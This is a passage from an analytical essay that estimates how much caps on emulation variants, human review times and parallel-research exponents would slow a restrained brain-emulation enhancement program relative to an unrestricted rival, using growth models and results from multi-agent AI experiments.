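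In models of AI research, too, making researchers think faster speeds up progress more than adding researchers does. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates how much faster AI software would improve if AI systems replaced the human researchers. Progress would be 2.8 times as fast with 30 times as many researchers, and 5.5 times as fast with the same number of researchers thinking 30 times as fast.

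The cap therefore limits research only when ten variants at top speed leave hardware unused. The table assumes that the machine can run 1,000 emulations at ordinary speed and that review takes no time. Both programs run their variants at top speed, and the unrestricted program uses the remaining hardware to run more variants.

| Top speed | Variants the unrestricted program runs | Gap, centred bell curve | Gap, one in 10,000 works |
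|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times ordinary | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 100 | 1.6 | 10 |
| 5 times | 200 | 1.8 | 20 |
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 2.1 | 95 |

A top speed of five times human speed is close to the 2026 memo's estimate for today's chips. Hanson expects emulations to eventually run at least a million times faster than people. A cap of ten could therefore slow the first programs a lot and later ones less, unless the amount of hardware grows faster than its top speed.

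Running variants faster shortens the test but not the review. With ten variants at a hundred times ordinary speed, a month-long test takes seven hours, but ten days of review still make the round last 10.3 days. Under the centred bell curve, this restrained program would progress 1.4 times as fast as a rival that ran 1,000 variants at ordinary speed. A rival that also ran ten fast variants but had no review would progress 34 times as fast as the restrained program. Extra speed can therefore make up for the cap on variants, but it greatly increases the factor by which review slows progress.

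Evidence from AI agents suggests that an unrestricted program would spend only part of its extra hardware on copies. *AIRA_2* (2026) tested teams of up to eight agents on machine learning competitions and fitted a curve to their scores. The best number of agents grew with the square root of the computing budget, so a budget 100 times as large would call for ten times as many agents, each working ten times as long. The paper limits this result to its own system, in which agents work separately and build on the best solutions found so far.

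### Shulman's growth model

The calculations so far treat the staff as fixed. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, written in 2008, Shulman considered a project whose emulations are also its researchers, so that progress increases the research workforce. He let s be the project's stock of knowledge in researcher-years, h its hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge makes emulations more efficient, so e depends on s. Knowledge then grows at the rate

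ds/dt = h × e(s)

Rearranging this gives the time needed to get from knowledge s₀ to knowledge s₁:

T = (1/h) × ∫ ds/e(s), with the integral running from s₀ to s₁

The integral does not contain h, so a project with a tenth of the hardware takes ten times as long to reach the same level of knowledge, whatever the relation between knowledge and efficiency. Shulman wrote that self-improvement would "slow to a crawl" with much less hardware, and that ten times more would bring an "immediate explosion". In his equation, knowledge follows the same curve in both cases, at different speeds. For example, if efficiency rises in proportion to knowledge, knowledge doubles at regular intervals, and the smaller project's intervals are ten times as long.

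The restrained program has the same hardware as its rival but may have less of it free for research. In one of the earlier cases, failed variants were retired but kept running at a tenth of ordinary speed, and they eventually took up 36% of the hardware. In Shulman's model, a project that lost this share from the start would take 1.6 times as long.

Shulman held hardware fixed, but hardware growth would change the pattern. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI research, assumes that total computing power quadruples every year. At that rate, a program that starts with a tenth of its rival's hardware would have as much after 1.7 years as the rival started with. It could then follow the same path, never more than 1.7 years behind. The loss therefore becomes a fixed delay, which matters less for larger improvements. A cap of ten variants would not become a fixed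 delay, because it stays at ten as hardware grows.

In the comments reprinted by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson objected that being good at making emulations does not necessarily help a project make cheaper ones, and that anyone with money can invest in research. The economist James Miller added that a lagging firm could borrow if investors expected it to profit. They were discussing whether a leader would pull away from its competitors, but their points also apply to a restrained program that loses hardware to retired variants. It could rent more hardware, though money would not help it get around a cap.

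### Diminishing returns to parallel research

Shulman's equation assumes that twice as many researchers learn twice as much. In practice they duplicate one another's work, and some steps have to wait for others. Economists allow for this with an exponent λ, usually between 0 and 1. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply a standard model of this kind, by the economist Charles Jones, to AI:

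dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research effort, and β is how much harder improvements become as technology advances. If two programs with constant effort aim for the same level of technology, β affects both equally, so it doesn't change the ratio of their times. The time each needs is proportional to 1/L^λ. If λ is 0.75, a tenfold cut in effort makes the work take 10^0.75 = 5.6 times as long.

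| λ | Slowdown from a tenfold cut | Slowdown from a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 5.6 | 32 |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

Most values researchers use for λ are assumptions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 and explains that historical data cannot easily separate duplicated effort from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Forethought uses 0.6 for researchers working in parallel. Its model also holds experimental computing power fixed, which reduces the effective exponent to 0.3 (range 0.15 to 0.6). *Agreements Have a Clock* applies an exponent of 0.5 to research computing, so quadrupling it doubles the pace.

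Statistical estimates are lower. In *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, Sequeira and Neves (2020) combined published studies and found an average exponent of about 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. In interviews cited by Forethought, AI researchers expected their progress to be 40% slower with a tenth of the computing power, which implies a similar exponent of 0.22.

Experiments with AI agents now allow more direct measurements. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) asked teams of agents to rebuild large programs, including the document converter pandoc, from scratch without internet access. A team of 128 agents passed more than 30% of the pandoc tests by the 30-minute check. A team of 32 first did so at the 60-minute check, and a team of eight at the 90-minute check. The team with a sixteenth as many agents took about three times as long, which implies an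 exponent near 0.4. This estimate is rough because the checks were half an hour apart.

In *AIRA_2*, the exponent varied widely. Eight agents took three hours to reach a score that a single agent took between 24 and 72 hours to reach. The single agent was therefore eight to 24 times slower, a greater slowdown than any exponent below 1 would give. Yet after 24 hours, teams of four and eight scored almost the same. Sharing also mattered. Eight agents that started afresh each time and shared nothing improved quickly at first, then levelled off at the score that one agent eventually reached alone.

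Larger teams do not always perform better. In *AutoScientists* (2026), the two smallest teams beat the standard team of nine on one biological task, and the largest team was never the best. The biggest successes provide little evidence about the effect of team size. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), about ten thousand agents worked at once to produce OpenAI's proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so we don't know how much slower a smaller team would have been.

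A constant exponent also implies that more researchers always help. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. However many of today's engineers join a robot factory, they will not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements in sequence. Only so many researchers can work usefully in parallel at any moment, though better tools can raise that limit. If an enhancement program could use only 100 variants at once, and λ were 0.75 up to that point, a cap of ten would slow it by a factor of 5.6 instead of 32.

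The exponents offer a rough check on the earlier distributions. For a hundredfold cut, from 1,000 variants to ten, the slowdowns of 2.1, 10, 15 and 95 correspond to exponents of about 0.16, 0.5, 0.59 and 0.99. The first three are within or close to the range that researchers use, but the last, from the case where one edit in 10,000 works, is well above it. This is only weak evidence against that case, because blind trials could have a higher exponent than ordinary research. Researchers duplicate one another's ideas, while variants with different edits need not duplicate anything. The exponent and the distribution describe the same loss, so multiplying their effects would count it twice.

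### The inputs that matter most

The next table starts from the gap of 2.8 under the moderate limits and makes one change at a time.

| Change | Speed gap |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8 |
| One edit in 10,000 works | 127 |
| Year-long tests at a thousandfold speed, with 30 days of human review | 175 |
| The same tests, with reviewers who run as fast as the variants | 2.3 |
| Half the unrestricted program's time goes to work that the limits do not affect | 1.9 |

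The result depends most on how rare useful edits are and on how long review takes compared with the test. These two effects multiply, so the gap can become very large. If one edit in 10,000 worked and a human board spent 30 days reviewing each nine-hour test, the restrained program would be about 7,900 times slower, taking about 150 years to make the progress the unrestricted program makes in a week.

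Other inputs, such as storage and upkeep, matter less. Work that the limits don't affect can halve the gap if it takes up half of the unrestricted program's time, but that only reduces a gap of 127 to 64.

A restrained program has far more control over how long review takes than over how rare useful edits are. It can pay for faster reviewers or ask for standing approval before it runs any variants. But it can raise the share of its edits that are useful only by learning more about the brain, and it has to test some edits to find out whether that worked.
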